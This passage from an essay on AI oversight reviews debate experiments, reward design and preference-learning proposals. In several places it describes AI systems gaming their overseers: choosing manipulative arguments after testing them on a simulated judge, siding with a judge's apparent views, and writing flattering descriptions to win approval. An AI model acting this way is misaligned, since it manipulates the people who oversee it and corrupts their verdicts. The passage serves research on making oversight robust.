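In both experiments, debate improved accuracy and a single adviser did not. This is good evidence that an opponent protects people from a one-sided presentation. But the protection was far from complete, since people in the 2026 experiment were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% if they had guessed.

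If the overseer is a committee, voting may help. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers, weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. A designer might use AI judges to simulate an overseer, but debate helped only some models, made no clear difference to most, and made one small model much less accurate.

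A debater can still gain from presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories and identify the culprit. The evidence stayed the same, but in some versions one side argued in a more manipulative style. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

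Liu and colleagues first tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept only the debates that swayed at least one model. Their estimate may therefore be higher than it would be for manipulations chosen at random. But an AI trying to win could select its arguments the same way, by testing them on a simulated overseer before showing them to the real one.

Someone also has to speak first, and we can't tell from the detective debates how much this matters. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so we can't separate any effect of order from differences between the stories.

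Experiments with AI models have produced different results on whether it is better to speak first or last. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that an AI judge favoured the side that spoke second, which could answer its opponent and have the last word. In *When Order Matters* (2026), several AI agents spoke in turn and the majority decided the answer, and the strongest agent's influence was 21 points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents debated abortion, climate change and gun violence. The order affected their attitudes early on, but those attitudes tended to converge by the end. The effect of order seems to depend on the format, so a designer could not correct for it simply by giving the second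 speaker a fixed handicap.

Both AIs can write their arguments at the same time, so that neither sees the other's before writing its own. The judge still has to read one of them first.

A more basic limitation is that the experiments with people all used questions with a correct answer. In a debate about the disease problem, one side could say that the certain programme saves 200 people and the other that it lets 400 die. Both would be telling the truth, so neither would have a lie to expose. Debate would make sure the minister heard both principles, but we couldn't use accuracy to tell whether it had improved the verdict.

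The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues did use moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. Before each debate in which the AIs spoke in turn, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's view, then let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side the judge seemed to favour. If AIs could choose their sides in the minister's debate, both might want to argue for whatever the minister already believed. Assigning sides by lot would prevent this, but the AIs could still tailor their arguments to the minister.

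### Rewarding neither approval nor disapproval

A designer could remove the AI's reason to persuade instead of setting two persuaders against each other. The AI would earn the same reward for its choice of presentation whether the overseer then approved or rejected the plan. Rewarding disapproval would be no better than rewarding approval, because the AI would then pick the description with a 35% chance of success and make good plans look bad.

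The AI would still need to choose a description. If it earned the same reward for all five, its choice would depend on habits from its earlier training. A model trained on people's ratings might keep using the most flattering description because it had learned to write that way.

The designer could reward something else, such as how well the overseer understood the facts, but a presentation that improves understanding can also raise approval. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment on preventive surgery, people who saw only graphs of deaths answered fewer questions correctly and were less likely to want surgery than people who saw only graphs of survivors. If an AI rewarded for understanding had to choose between the two, it would show the survivors, and more people would want the operation. This choice has a good justification that doesn't depend on approving of surgery, so the presentation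 might be authoritative in the earlier sense, but it would still favour surgery.

The incentive can also return through the choice of plan. Suppose one AI proposes plans and earns a reward when the overseer approves them, while a second AI writes the briefings and isn't rewarded for approval. The first AI could learn which plans sound good when described in the second AI's usual style. To prevent this, the designer would have to stop rewarding approval of plans as well, which would remove the signal the first AI was supposed to follow.

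Even so, this remedy would stop training from steadily pushing the AI towards more flattering descriptions. A developer who has stopped rewarding approval should still check whether the remedy worked by measuring how much the model's wording affects approval. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that they believed to be equal in scale and found the later one 3.5 points more persuasive, with a much smaller share of accurate claims. They could not see what OpenAI had changed in its training.

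### Asking what a person will endorse later

Some recent proposals try to avoid relying on a single moment of approval. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with AI, so an AI cannot treat those preferences as a fixed target. They model an interaction as a path over which the state of the world and the person's beliefs and preferences all change. They treat how the AI presents information and frames options as a separate part of the model, which designers control, so that one can ask how much of a change in someone's preferences came from the framing.

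One of their conditions is reflective endorsement, which they judge at a chosen end time, T. In simplified notation,

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where θ_T stands for the person's preferences at time T, D measures how dissatisfied they would then be with the path as a whole, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. The condition rules out an AI that satisfies a passing urge which the person will soon regret.

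However, the path helps shape the preferences that the overseer later uses to judge it. A minister could be content a year later with whichever programme their briefing favoured, and D would be low either way. The verdict may also depend on T, since the minister might regret the gamble after a week, when it has failed, but defend it after a year.

Kanwal and Tran add other conditions that help, including limits on how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences. They measure each shift against a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed under some other policy. But that policy also has to present the options in some way. If it uses the "saved" briefing, an AI that uses the "die" briefing counts as influencing the minister, and the reverse is true if it uses the "die" briefing.

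The proposal therefore stipulates the end time, the baseline, the tolerance for dissatisfaction and how to measure changes in preferences. Kanwal and Tran say that these choices involve value judgements and need more research. They want to govern an AI's influence responsibly and do not promise neutrality. That is a reasonable aim, since people can at least check a stated limit and argue about it.

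### Working out preferences in a conversation

Another approach is to help people form their preferences before an AI learns from them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system for interviewing people about what they value. The person comments on a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model then lists features the person seems to care about and suggests others they might consider. The person responds and can revise their comments, repeating these steps until they say their view is stable. They also answer questions about the cases that are hardest for the system to predict, and the system then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases.

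Blair and colleagues tested this with 21 people who each defined "respectful" behaviour in a game about picking apples, and with 9 people who judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The system predicted their later judgements better than a version without the reflective conversation, by 68% to 59% in the game and 65% to 53% in the dilemmas. Both studies were small. In the dilemmas, a conventional model did better still (79%), though it needed 30 examples from each person instead of 6.

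The conversation also led several participants to revise their idea of respect, after the system suggested features they had not considered. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit, and it may well be one, since a person can overlook something that matters to them. But the judgements used to test the system came after the conversation, so the accuracy figures measure how well the system predicted the views people held by then. The figures do not show whether different suggestions would have led to the same views.

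To find out, researchers could give similar people different examples and suggestions and compare the definitions they reach. Without such a test, the proposal stipulates which examples a person sees first, which alternatives the model suggests, and when reflection ends. Reflection ends when the person says their view is stable, although time limits also played a part in the studies, where each participant could go back and revise only once.

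### Relying on what people reject

Perhaps it is easier to identify what people reject than what they want. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that an AI should learn safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency mainly from prohibitions. Which of two answers is better depends on who is asking and why, but an answer that names the wrong capital city is wrong for everyone. Each new prohibition also narrows the range of acceptable answers without readmitting any that earlier ones excluded. Cheng thinks enough prohibitions would leave only answers that are at least roughly acceptable.

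The paper contains no new experiments, but Cheng cites several cases in which training on negative examples succeeded. In one, a method that only penalised wrong answers in mathematics did as well as standard methods. Mathematics suits this approach because mistakes can be checked reliably. Cheng accepts that qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by prohibition.

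The argument assumes that prohibitions are separate from each other and don't change with the context. That is plausible for factual errors and contradictions, but much less so for judgements of harm. A rating of how harmful a request is expresses a kind of rejection, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that these ratings varied with the wording. One person scored one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. An AI that learned from this person's rejections would learn to refuse one wording and accept the other.

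Prohibitions can also conflict. "Do not risk saving no one" rules out the gamble, "do not consign people to certain death" rules out the certain programme, and the minister would reject inaction under both the "saved" and "die" wordings. An AI that ruled out everything the minister would reject under at least one wording would have no options left. If it ruled out only what the minister would reject under both, it would exclude inaction but still have to choose between the two programmes.
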